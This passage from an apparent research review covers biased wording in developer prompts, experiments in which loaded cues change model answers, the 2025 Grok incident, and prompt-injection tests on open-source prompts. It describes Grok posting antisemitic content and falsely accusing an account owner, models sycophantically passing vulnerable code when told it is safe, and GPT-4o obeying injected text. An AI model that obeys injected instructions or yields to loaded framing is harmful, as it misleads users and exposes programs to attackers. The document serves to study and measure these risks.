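Of the 97 confirmed prompts, 30 invite the model to agree ("Am I right?"), 25 frame something in loaded terms and 12 express unwarranted confidence. Each of the other five types of cue appears in fewer than ten prompts. Some cues are very mild, such as a request to "Add more exciting css" (the code that sets a web page's appearance), which counts as framing. Sovrano and colleagues didn't test whether any of these cues changed ChatGPT's answer.

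The 1.84% is a share of the 5,269 coding prompts that the first classifier had flagged as suspicious, not of all coding prompts. The safer figure is 97 out of all 35,784 prompts, or 0.27%. Both percentages are lower bounds for their own populations, since the reviewer accepted only explicit, unambiguous cues and nobody checked the prompts that the models had discarded.

Comparing either figure with the 3.46% doesn't show that stereotypes are more common than cognitive-bias cues in software, because people typing to ChatGPT write things like "i should have mentioned", which would be odd in a prompt that a program sends automatically. But a leading phrase in a developer prompt goes to the model every time the program uses the prompt, rather than affecting a single conversation as it would in a chat. Nobody seems to have looked for cognitive-bias cues in embedded prompts on this scale.

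### What three kinds of bias in English leave out

Rzig and colleagues chose gender, race and sexuality because earlier research on biased software had covered them well, and they believe their method would extend to other characteristics. The audit has no category for a prompt that assumes every customer is Christian, under 40 or able to walk. For comparison, Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested how models treat 50 demographic groups and argued that AI audits should include system prompts.

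*Bias Ahead* (Voria, De Lucia and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader approach by looking for risky subjects. It defines a "sensitive prompt" as one that isn't biased itself but is likely to draw biased or harmful answers because of its topic, which sounds close to bias-proneness. Its seven categories include religion, politics, mental health, and an identity category that covers disability and ethnicity. Two trained annotators labelled 12,801 prompts and marked 2,710 (21%) as sensitive. This figure doesn't measure how common such prompts are in software, because ChatGPT wrote about a quarter of the prompts for the study and the rest came from people chatting with models.

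Sensitivity also differs from bias-proneness. The list of sensitive prompts includes "Can I die when I stop eating meat?", which has little to do with any social group. KC's prompt touches on no sensitive subject, so a check for sensitive topics would probably pass it. Stereotypes often enter through ordinary material such as job titles, and a developer who screens only for sensitive subjects will miss them.

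Rzig and colleagues also left out other languages, keeping only prompts that they took to be English. *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) covers Italian, where most nouns for people have a masculine and a feminine form. Its 3,600 answers from ChatGPT and Gemini show that prompts with no stated gender can still draw stereotyped text about people in different jobs. Someone who wrote KC's prompt in Italian would also normally have to choose between *segretario* and *segretaria*, so a sentence that is neutral or at worst bias-prone in English would state a gender outright. The English rate therefore can't be used as an estimate for Italian, and it's not obvious how the two categories should apply to Italian prompts.

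*Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) reports that several features of a prompt's style can carry information about gender, and that these features affect how models behave even when the prompt contains no explicit label. An audit that looks only for pronouns and job titles would miss these cues. This matters most where users' own writing fills the placeholders, since an audit that fills them with invented values doesn't cover that writing.

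### The nearest thing to a second audit

Other large studies of prompts and the code around them have mostly examined things other than biased wording. Patsakis and colleagues counted language about safety, law and injection in system prompts but did not check for stereotypes. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues found at least one of their nine code smells in 73.55% of projects, but they examined the code that calls the model, not the wording of the prompt. Lin and colleagues' audit of commercial system prompts is closer because it includes a fairness category, but a prompt can contain a good instruction about fairness and still refer to every customer as "he". Tian and colleagues' taxonomy of prompt defects includes prompt injection and unclosed quotation marks but not biased wording, which may help explain why so few people have counted it.

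The closest parallel is *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025), which covers 2.1 million English greetings from an entertainment site where people build characters for others to chat with. A greeting opens the conversation and also serves as a prompt to the model. Unlike most developer prompts, it is visible to the user, and its author is usually a hobbyist.

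Two graduate students who didn't know the purpose of the study each read 300 random greetings and compared the role given to the user with the other characters. They rated the user as less powerful in 42.8% of their answers and more powerful in 16.8%. They rated the user as more feminine in 33.3% and less feminine in 9.7%. Automatic analysis of the phrases that describe each character found differences in the same direction.

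How much of this is bias is debatable, since a lot of it is romantic fiction that users seek out. It also isn't a prevalence figure like the 3.46%. A greeting that casts the user as a shy new student need not be biased on its own, and the skew appears only across hundreds of greetings. Rzig and colleagues had GPT-4o read one prompt at a time, so it could not have detected a pattern such as nearly all the secretaries in their sample being women and nearly all the engineers men.

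## Experiments and a case on how biased wording changes a model's answers

Biased wording in a prompt matters only if it changes the model's answers, which an audit of the prompt's text can't show. To test this, researchers keep the task the same, change the wording around it and compare the answers, mostly using prompts they wrote themselves.

### Telling the model who it is talking to

In *Position is Power*, Neumann and colleagues tested whether information about a user has a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. They tested six commercial models from 2024, one large and one small from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used 50 descriptions of people, such as "Socialist", "Christian" and "Unionized Worker", mostly from categories that EU data-protection law treats as especially sensitive, including race, religion, politics and health.

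The experiment had five conditions. In the control, the system prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant." In the second, the system prompt also described the user as, for example, a socialist. In the third, the user wrote "I am a socialist" instead. The other two conditions implied the identity through the person's likes, habits and values, one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message.

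Each model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences, which makes 2,500 descriptions per condition. A small classifier scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1. If $s_{i,j}$ is the score when the model describes group $j$ to audience $i$, the bias in a condition is

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\max_i s_{i,j} - \min_i s_{i,j}\right).$$

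A value of zero would mean that the model describes each group equally negatively to everyone. Neumann and colleagues subtracted the value for the user's message from the value for the system prompt, with these results for explicitly stated identities:

| Developer | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |
| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
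| Google | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

When the identity was in the system prompt, the gap between the harshest and mildest description of a group was wider by a third of the whole scale for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, with practically no difference. Hints about identity had weaker effects (0.166 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and for the small Gemini model the difference was slightly negative.

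For example, when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that political centrists preserve a status quo of inequality and worker exploitation. When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists lack courage and conviction. When the same users identified themselves in their own messages, both got a bland paragraph describing centrists as people who draw on ideas from the left and the right.

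That is a large change, but position may not be the main cause. The system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. A model that follows instructions well should slant its answer more when given that instruction, wherever it appears. This could also explain why the larger models showed bigger differences. Isolating the effect of position would require putting the same words in both places.

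The measure takes the most extreme of 50 audiences at each end, so one odd answer can widen the range. The error bars show how much the groups differ, and Neumann and colleagues say the bars don't indicate statistical significance. Still, a developer could easily write a line like theirs to make a product feel personal, and the experiment shows that such a line can turn a neutral description into a hostile one.

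To test decisions in the other half of the experiment, Neumann and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios in areas such as healthcare, disaster response and financial services, each with four cases to rank by priority. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Four cases make six pairs, so swapping two adjacent cases lowers τ from 1 to about 0.67.

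In an organ-transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, B, C, D when the user wrote that they were Black. When the system prompt contained this information instead, the model ranked them A, C, B, D and wrote its reasoning in an imitation of African American speech. Across the scenarios, explicit identities moved rankings further from the control when they were in the system prompt than when they were in the user's message, except with Claude 3.5 Haiku, though the amounts were broadly similar. When the identity was only implied, the larger models' rankings moved further if the hint was in the user's message.

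None of the five conditions added an irrelevant detail, such as the user owning a bicycle. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how much of the reordering comes from identity and how much from adding any sentence to the prompt.

### Pairs of software dilemmas with and without a cue

The cognitive-bias benchmark that Sovrano and colleagues used has tighter controls. It has 2,368 pairs of software-engineering dilemmas, and each dilemma offers two options. The two dilemmas in a pair differ only in a cue, such as a remark that it would be "more exciting to release now and worry later". A program in Prolog, a language for formal logic, confirms that both versions lead to the same decision under the same engineering rules.

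Sovrano and colleagues gave both versions to six inexpensive models, five times each. The answer differed between the two versions in about 12.9% of pairs. The rate rose with the number of logical steps the dilemma required, from 8.1% in the easiest quarter to 17.0% in the hardest. In earlier work with the same benchmark, the rate ranged from 5.9% for anchoring cues to 35.3% for hindsight cues, which reveal how things turned out. Hindsight is arguably the least clear-cut bias of the eight, since people often treat an outcome as evidence about a decision.

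The 12.9% includes any change of answer, even one away from the option the cue favours. The cue may not have caused some of these changes, because models can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.

Forcing a choice between two options also seems to inflate the effect. Sovrano and colleagues took 40 pairs on which the original answers had differed and replaced the two-option question with "What do you suggest?" Two people read the free-form answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and a third settled disagreements. For each model, the recommendation changed in only 40% of these pairs. Some of the drop is expected because the researchers selected pairs whose answers had differed the first time. The third reader also counted hybrid or unclear answers as no change.

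The cues were also in the dilemma, where a user would type them, rather than in a developer's standing instructions. Sovrano and colleagues found few explicit cues in developers' real conversations with ChatGPT, so the rate across all such prompts is much lower than the 12.9% for prompts with a cue.

### Telling a code reviewer that the code is safe

A prompt that asks a model to check code for security flaws may also include a remark about the code's quality. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such remarks matter. The study used 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 files in which developers had fixed one, all from real open-source projects. Six models judged every file under five versions of the review prompt, for a total of 14,910 queries. The versions ranged from a strong statement that the file contained a specific type of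 vulnerability to a strong statement that it did not, with a neutral request in the middle.

The table compares the neutral request with the strong statement that the code was safe. For fixed files, each figure is 100% minus the published share of those files that the model correctly passed.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged: neutral, then "safe" | Fixed files flagged: neutral, then "safe" |
| --- | --- | --- |
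| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2%, 3.6% | 96.8%, 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4%, 8.5% | 68.4%, 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8%, 53.8% | 95.2%, 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4%, 75.5% | 95.7%, 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5%, 79.4% | 92.8%, 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7%, 88.8% | 88.0%, 71.2% |

On identical code, GPT-4o-mini went from flagging nearly everything to flagging almost nothing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had no statistically significant drop on the vulnerable files. Milder wording, which only suggested that the code was secure, changed detection by less than two percentage points for four of the six models but cut it by 23 points for GPT-4o-mini and 54 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

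The misleading statement mainly changed how readily the models flagged files, so the first column should not be read as a loss of skill. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini already had almost no ability to tell vulnerable files from fixed ones, flagging both equally often. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the two flagging rates grew from 1.7 points to 20.6.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also checked whether the models identified the real flaw when they flagged a vulnerable file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42.4% of its alarms under the neutral prompt and 58.5% under the misleading one. Multiplying by the detection rates gives about 41% and 44% of vulnerable files correctly diagnosed, respectively. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives 52% and 55%. So the alarms that these two newer models stopped raising were mostly wrong about the flaw. GPT-4o-mini, however, mostly stopped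 finding the real flaws, and correctly diagnosed only 8 of the 247 files when the prompt called them safe.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found a similar framing effect in vulnerability detection, with every tested model's answers shifting in the expected direction. Anchors had less consistent effects. Explicitly stating that the code had previously been judged safe reduced the share of vulnerabilities found by 18.39 percentage points for Qwen 3 and 11.95 for Claude, but increased it for GPT.

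### Whether newer models ignore such cues

Many of these models are old by 2026 standards, and a developer might reasonably expect biased wording to change newer models' answers less. Claude Opus 4.5's results in code review support that expectation. Sovrano and colleagues make no claim about frontier models, which they left out partly because a full run on just one would have cost $3,000 to $8,000.

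The evidence on anchoring is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reviews two studies in which larger models or reasoning models (those that work through a problem before answering) were less anchored. It also cites Lou and Sun, who found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the anchor number. More reasoning doesn't reliably help. When Sovrano and colleagues asked their models to reason step by step, the average rate of changed answers rose from 12.9% to 16.1%.

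Results for models released in 2026 are strong evidence that the problem persists. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models that can search for information as they work, and measured significant anchoring in all of them. The shift was 26.0 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 16.5 for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Fable 5 shifted less, by 9.6 points. The result evidently depends on how anchoring is tested, because nine of the ten models showed no detectable shift in a condition labelled "passive".

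Some apparent resistance may also arise because tests look only for human errors. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models released since 2025 for six biases. Anchoring shifted their answers in the same direction as people's, but on four of the other five biases every model leaned the opposite way, most clearly on framing. A test that counts only human-like shifts would record such a model as unbiased, even though the wording changed its answer.

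There is less evidence on social identity, and nobody appears to have repeated the *Position is Power* experiment on models from 2026. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) resembles the case of KC, the secretary persona, because it used the system prompt to give the model itself an identity. Two copies of a model discussed a question on which they disagreed, and the researchers counted how often the one with the identity conceded. Open-weight models (which anyone can download) generally conceded less often when given any identity, and the drop was larger for a Black, older or female character than for a white, young or male one.

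By contrast, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that a user's stated identity on abortion affected later answers about gun control only for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. But the user revealed that identity in conversation, which is the weaker position in Neumann and colleagues' results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels, and found that the choice of cue can change the conclusion. A null result with one cue is therefore weak evidence about the others.

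### Grok's system prompt in 2025

Evidence about prompts that companies shipped is scarcer. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) examined image generators that use a language model to interpret the user's request, and found that removing their default system prompts sharply reduced the demographic terms in the intermediate text. The best-known case is Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it.

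Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI updated Grok's system prompt. The new instructions were to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler, making antisemitic remarks about surnames and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and Grok stopped posting text replies.

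A few days later, xAI attributed the posts to other instructions, although this line seems the obvious cause. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that a software update late on 7 July had restored outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. It said it had run ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see which one matters, and blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

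If xAI is right, two of the three harmful lines mention no social group or political opinion, so an audit for stereotyped wording would pass them. They are closer to bias-prone prompts, except that their effect depends on the text the program inserts. For example, an instruction to match the tone of a post is harmless in a thread about baseball but dangerous in one started by neo-Nazis. The fix is consistent with this explanation. Text added to the prompt on 12 July, reproduced in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, instructed Grok not to parrot its context and to base its answers on independent analysis.

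Outsiders can't confirm any of this. xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts after an earlier incident. But the programmer Simon Willison (2025), who quoted the statement on his blog, wrote the following week that the line about offending the politically correct does not appear in the history of the published prompts. The statement also gives no figures for how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which is compatible with xAI's explanation but puts more emphasis on the users' role. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, because such models initially train on unfiltered online text.

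Two earlier incidents had simpler causes. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, which an xAI engineer blamed on an employee acting alone. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorized change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company also said the change had bypassed its review process. In both cases Grok roughly followed its prompt. The July case is more relevant to biased wording because, according to xAI, nobody had asked for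 the result.

The Grok case shows that a few lines in a system prompt can plausibly contribute to extreme output in a product with a huge audience, and that the company may notice only after the public does. It can't show how often this happens, because it became famous for going so badly. Many developers have presumably told a chatbot to be blunt or match a user's tone without comparable results.

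### A changed answer and a harmed person

The experiments measured changes in text, which do not by themselves show that anyone was harmed. Neumann and colleagues argue that their effects carry through to real-world decisions, but they tested invented scenarios and varied the identity of the person asking for help, not of the patients or applicants being ranked. Their results therefore don't show that the models gave any group a smaller share of anything. They also say they did not set out to judge whether the differences were good or bad. Users would want some adaptation to an audience.

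A flaw missed in code review hurts someone only if other checks also miss it and an attacker exploits it. In the software dilemmas, an engineer still has to accept a changed recommendation before it has any effect.

One of Grok's posts claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account and accused its owner of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. NPR found that the account appeared to be unrelated to the woman, and that what seemed to be the same video had been on TikTok since 2021. The post publicly and falsely accused the owner of an identifiable account, regardless of how much Grok's answers shifted on average.

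Small average shifts can still matter, because if a CV-scoring prompt slightly favours one group, the errors accumulate over thousands of applicants instead of cancelling out. None of these experiments measured that harm, which would require comparing a deployed system's decisions about real people with and without the wording. Other harms would be easier to see, such as the LinkedIn prompt producing a summary that calls a woman "he".

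## Injection tests on prompts taken from open-source code

Rzig and colleagues also tried 42 known prompt-injection attacks on their sample of developer prompts and found that 10.75% of the prompts were vulnerable, about three times the share with biased wording. The rate in the whole collection is probably lower, perhaps 4% to 7%, because the sample has too many prompts with several placeholders. The result applies only to GPT-4o, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on another model.

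### How the test works

The 42 attacks came from the open web and from a company dataset that Rzig and colleagues could not name under the rules of anonymous peer review. Each attack is text designed to make the model produce a particular uncommon string. The testing program records a success if that string appears in the answer, so nobody has to judge whether the model misbehaved.

The program puts one attack in one placeholder, fills the others with harmless invented values, sends the prompt to GPT-4o and searches the answer for the string. It repeats this for each of the 42 attacks in each placeholder. The Pr. Vivian prompt has one placeholder, so it would need 42 attempts. The LinkedIn prompt has four, so it would need 168. In 42 of those, the attack would replace the person's headline, and the name, description and work experience would be invented.

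A single success makes a prompt vulnerable. If $s(p,a,h)$ is 1 when attack $a$ works in placeholder $h$ of prompt $p$, and 0 when it fails, the verdict on the prompt is

$$V(p) = \max_{a,\,h}\; s(p,a,h),$$

and the 10.75% is the average of $V$ over the sample. Going by the published group sizes, testing the whole sample takes at least 240,000 attempts. Rzig and colleagues don't report how many of these succeeded. If each vulnerable prompt gave way only once, the attack success rate would be about 0.1%. If most of them gave way to dozens of attacks, it would be many times higher.

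One vulnerable prompt printed in the paper asks for a JSON array (a structured list that programs can read) of questions and answers, with placeholders for the number of pairs and the kind of question. When the second placeholder contained an attack, GPT-4o still wrote a question about the capital of France and answered it correctly. But it added a second answer in the voice of a joking, unrestricted character, who said the world's largest underground cheese factory was beneath Paris. The added answer is harmless, although a program expecting one answer per question might fail on it. The test measures whether the model obeys inserted text, so even a trivial result like this counts as a success.

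In *Developer Prompts in Practice*, the conference version of the study, Rzig and colleagues describe a control in which they sent the attacks to GPT-4o without a developer prompt and confirmed that they worked. So when an attack fails inside a prompt, the surrounding text must usually be the reason. Most prompts with placeholders withstood all 42 attacks, though probably few of their developers had injection in mind. An ordinary instruction such as "summarise the following" may help simply by giving the model another task.

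The procedure can show that a prompt is vulnerable, but a prompt that resists 42 known attack strings may still be vulnerable to another. The conference paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that the procedure accurately detects whether a prompt can deflect any attack in its placeholders.

### From the sample to the collection

A prompt without a placeholder gives the test nowhere to put an attack. Such prompts make up half of the cleaned collection but only 378 of the 2,173 in the sample. Rzig and colleagues don't explain how they counted them. If they counted all of them as safe, the 234 or so vulnerable prompts must come from the other 1,795, which is a rate of 13%. Prompts with placeholders are 49.7% of the collection, so if the same 13% applied to all of them, the rate in the collection would be

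$$0.130 \times 0.497 \approx 6.5\%.$$

This estimate is inferred from the published figures, and Rzig and colleagues do not report one. It assumes that a prompt with six placeholders is no more likely to be vulnerable than a prompt with one. That is doubtful, because it faces 252 attacks in the test instead of 42.

If every placeholder instead has the same independent chance $q$ of letting at least one attack through, a prompt with $h$ placeholders is vulnerable with probability $1-(1-q)^h$. A $q$ of about 4.4% reproduces the number of vulnerable prompts in the sample if we treat prompts in the "six or more" group as having six placeholders. The estimated vulnerability rate in the collection is then 4.2%, because most prompts there have few placeholders or none.

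The table adds two extreme cases. All four rows are arithmetic on the published figures, and all four are consistent with the 10.75%.

| Assumption about the vulnerable prompts | Rate in the cleaned collection |
| --- | --- |
| All have exactly one placeholder | 14.5% |
| The rate is the same for any number of placeholders | 6.5% |
| Each placeholder adds the same independent chance | 4.2% |
| All have six or more placeholders | 1.5% |

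The extremes are very unlikely, but the two middle rows are both reasonable, and one is 50% larger than the other. Rzig and colleagues' program records which placeholder each successful attack used, so they could settle the question by reporting a vulnerability rate for each group.

Sampling error is small by comparison. For a simple random sample of 2,173 prompts, the 95% margin on 10.75% is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1075 \times 0.8925}{2173}} \approx 0.013,$$

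or about 1.3 percentage points either way. That gives a range of 9.4% to 12.1%, but only for a population with the same mix of placeholders as the sample, which the collection doesn't have.

### Numbers that don't match

The group sizes add up to 450 more prompts than the stated size of the cleaned collection. The 6.5% figure could be anywhere from 6.4% to 6.6%, depending on which group has the extra prompts.

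*Developer Prompts in Practice* gives a sample size of 2,320 prompts, which is probably a mistake or a count from another stage of the work. The full paper lists the same seven group sample sizes as the preprint, and these add up to 2,173. An extra 147 prompts should have changed the rates at least slightly.

Neither sample size gives exactly the headline rate of 10.75%. Out of 2,173 prompts, 233 vulnerable ones would be 10.72% and 234 would be 10.77%. Out of 2,320, the nearest possible rates are 10.73% and 10.78%. Rzig and colleagues also report fixing 41.81% of the vulnerable prompts in their repair trial. The only count between 190 and 255 that can produce that percentage is 232, with 97 fixed. Since 232 is 10.75% of about 2,158, perhaps 15 of the 2,173 prompts dropped out of the test, for example because a call to the model failed.

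This inference also supports the view that Rzig and colleagues counted prompts without placeholders as safe. If they had left those prompts out, the headline figure would mean about 193 vulnerable prompts out of 1,795, and no whole number of repairs out of 193 gives 41.81%. The conference abstract says that "over 10.75%" of prompts are vulnerable, but the paper contains no higher figure.

### What makes the rate too high or too low

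The test treats every placeholder as one an attacker can fill, which raises the rate. For example, the assistant prompt has placeholders for the date, the time and the user's request. Two thirds of the attempts on such a prompt put the attack in the date or the time, which the computer's clock presumably supplies. If only those attempts worked, the test would count the prompt as vulnerable even though no outsider could exploit it.

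Mao and colleagues give some idea of how common this is. They sorted the placeholders in 2,163 prompt templates from PromptSet by what they hold. About half of the templates (50.9%) have a placeholder for the main material, such as a document or a piece of code, and 24.5% have one for the user's question. Short settings such as a language or a username appear in 43.4%, and background such as the chat history in 19.5%. A template can have several kinds, so these percentages overlap. The model that did most of the sorting was right on 81% of a checked sample. A stranger could well have written the document, whereas a language setting often comes from a menu, where nobody can type a paragraph of instructions.

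Testing prompts outside their programs probably also raises the rate. A real program might limit input length, screen input for suspicious text, or reject answers in the wrong format. It might also send the developer's instructions and the user's text as separate messages, as most chat prompts in the newer collection by Basmov and colleagues do. Rzig and colleagues sent each completed prompt as a single text, so GPT-4o had fewer cues for telling the instructions from the user's text.

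Searching for a target string can produce both false positives and false negatives. If an attack contains its target string, a program that corrects grammar could return the corrected text with the string still in it, and the test would record a success even though the program had only corrected the grammar. Rzig and colleagues don't say whether any of their attacks contain their target strings. Copying is common, though. When Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) filled in and ran prompts from PromptSet for *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, whole phrases from a placeholder reappeared word for word in the output in 33.1% of 8,119 cases.

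Conversely, an attack can disrupt an answer without producing the exact string, and the test then records the attack as failed. The scoring method can affect results substantially. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection against AI agents, a language model judged 19.6% of attempts successful, while a fixed automatic rule found 15.4%, about a fifth fewer. These are shares of attempts, so they aren't comparable with the 10.75%.

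The rate may be too low, mainly because Rzig and colleagues used the same 42 already known attacks on every prompt. A real attacker can read an open-source prompt, write text to suit it, and keep trying until something works. The review *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) likewise warns that attackers with strong motives and resources may succeed more often than existing benchmarks suggest.

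Counting prompts without placeholders as safe also lowers the rate. The prompt about KC, the friendly secretary, has no placeholder, but if a chatbot uses it as a system prompt, any user message that follows could contain an injection. Other prompts lack a placeholder only because PromptSet stores their pieces separately. The test doesn't measure whether either kind is vulnerable.

The published data are not enough to work out the net effect of these errors. The 10.75% could be far too high as an estimate of how many prompts outsiders can hijack in running software. But the 13% among prompts with placeholders is more like a minimum for someone who controls a placeholder and has time to experiment, at least on GPT-4o.

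### How much depends on the model

Rzig and colleagues used only GPT-4o for the injection test, citing time and cost, and expected similarly advanced models to give similar results. That expectation seems optimistic. In *INFUSE*, where a model judged whether attacks succeeded, the success rate was 8.4% of attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5, 33.8% against GPT-4o-mini and 41.9% against a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

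A low attack success rate isn't always a sign of resistance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 3.2% on the same benchmark because a spending limit cut its runs short, and an agent can't follow injected instructions after it stops. Tests of prompts from GitHub could have a similar problem. If a prompt is a fragment that makes no sense, the model may only ask for clarification, and the test would then count the prompt as safe.

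Small models differ even more. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested ten open models on the same 94 inputs, with no protective filter. The vulnerability rate was 71.3% for the smallest Qwen 3 model tested, which has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and 30.9% for a Llama 3.2 model with one billion. The rate was zero for all six models with three billion parameters or more.

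The six perfect scores are hard to believe, given that a third of the *INFUSE* attempts against GPT-4o-mini succeeded. The test is also closer to a jailbreak test than to the test by Rzig and colleagues, because its inputs included role-playing jailbreaks and went straight to the models, with no developer prompt to override. Still, it clearly shows that the same list of attacks can have completely different success rates on different models.

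The tests also used GPT-4o, while most of the sampled programs were written for other models. The function that comments on a product description calls text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, and the programs in PromptSet most often call gpt-3.5-turbo. The 10.75% therefore describes old prompts on what was then a new model. It doesn't show how vulnerable the programs were when their developers wrote them, or would be after an upgrade to a 2026 model.

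Repeating the test would be fairly simple. Rzig and colleagues' program can call other models, and they have released their code and results. Someone could run the same prompts and attacks on several current models and publish the results grouped by number of placeholders. Extending the test to other programming languages or to non-English prompts would take more work.

### From an obeyed instruction to a dangerous action

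Two later studies of open-source code examine what programs do with the model's answer. They do not repeat the injection test, but they help show when a vulnerable prompt could cause serious damage.

Xu and colleagues also started from PromptSet, but went back to the source files. They used an AI agent to find each call to a model, infer plausible values for the placeholders from the surrounding code, and run the completed prompt. Three language models then labelled how the content of each placeholder showed up in the output, and the researchers kept a label if at least two models chose it. The placeholder influenced the output in 93% of the 8,119 cases.

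A placeholder without influence in normal use isn't necessarily safe, because the model may ignore an ordinary value and still react to an instruction in the same place. In a smaller security test by Xu and colleagues, 30 cases were labeled as ones where the model ignored the placeholder. Human reviewers judged that an attacker could still get content through in four of them.

The injection test used a random tenth of the dataset, narrowed to the 62 files that contain a dangerous operation, such as running code, executing a system command or querying a database. Three reviewers read the code and the model's output to judge whether an attacker with full control of a placeholder could get content through the model's answer and into the dangerous operation. By majority vote, they confirmed this for 22 files (35%). An attacker could run code in seven of these, tamper with a database query in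 seven, run system commands in five, and make the program fetch a web address of the attacker's choice in two. The last file loaded data in an unsafe way.

The 35% covers only files with a dangerous operation, so it isn't an update of the 10.75%. Like Rzig and colleagues, the reviewers assumed that an attacker controlled the placeholder. They also traced where content could go instead of sending attacks to a model. The results varied greatly with the model's task. The reviewers found a route to the dangerous operation in 52 of the 61 cases where the model wrote code based on the placeholder, but in none of the 11 where it only wrote a general summary.

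*TaintP2X*, a paper by He, Wang and colleagues for an April 2026 software-engineering conference, searched 4,772 open-source projects for routes that carry a language model's output into sensitive functions. The tool reads a program's code without running it, marks everything a model returns as untrusted, and traces whether it reaches any of 236 such functions. A language model then discards routes where outsiders can't influence the prompt or where the program properly checks the answer before using it.

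The tool reported 101 routes in 75 projects, 1.6% of those examined. Of these, 74 led to running code or system commands, 15 to reading or writing files, nine to web requests, two to sending email and one to a database query. When the paper appeared, developers had confirmed seven as vulnerabilities and fixed five. The others may be false alarms or reports that developers had not yet answered. The tool also misses some real cases, since it found only 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities in a separate check.

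Much of the gap between 35% and 1.6% comes from which projects were counted. He and colleagues counted every project they collected, including those that do nothing riskier than display the model's answer. Such a project could have a prompt that fails against all 42 attacks and still not be among the 75, while a program that runs whatever code the model writes could be among them even if its prompt withstood every attack.

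## Studies of live chatbots and automated coding workflows

Tests on working products have given both higher and lower rates than tests on prompts taken from code. Custom chatbots on the large platforms reveal their hidden prompts about 90% of the time. But one audit of online shops found that customers' text had reached the chatbot in only 13 of 100 shops. Outsiders could exploit the AI in only about 4% of automated coding workflows. The studies count different things, and the highest figures mostly come from one fairly easy attack.

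### Chatbot plugins on ordinary websites

Kaya and colleagues studied the chatbots that small organisations add to their websites with plugins, which are ready-made components from other companies. The plugin connects visitors to a commercial model such as GPT-4, and the site's owner writes the system prompt. The researchers chose seven plugins for WordPress (the most widely used software for building websites) and ten that work on any site, leaving out expensive enterprise products such as Zendesk. They searched for traces of these 17 plugins in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 10,417 sites in the August 2024 edition and 17,474 in April 2025.

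Of 200 randomly chosen sites with traces of a chatbot in their code, 162 had a visible chatbot and 125 had one that answered. The most common fault was that the owner's OpenAI account had run out of quota. If the same 62.5% rate holds across all 10,417 sites, about 6,500 had a working chatbot. The full list includes local governments, universities and international airports.

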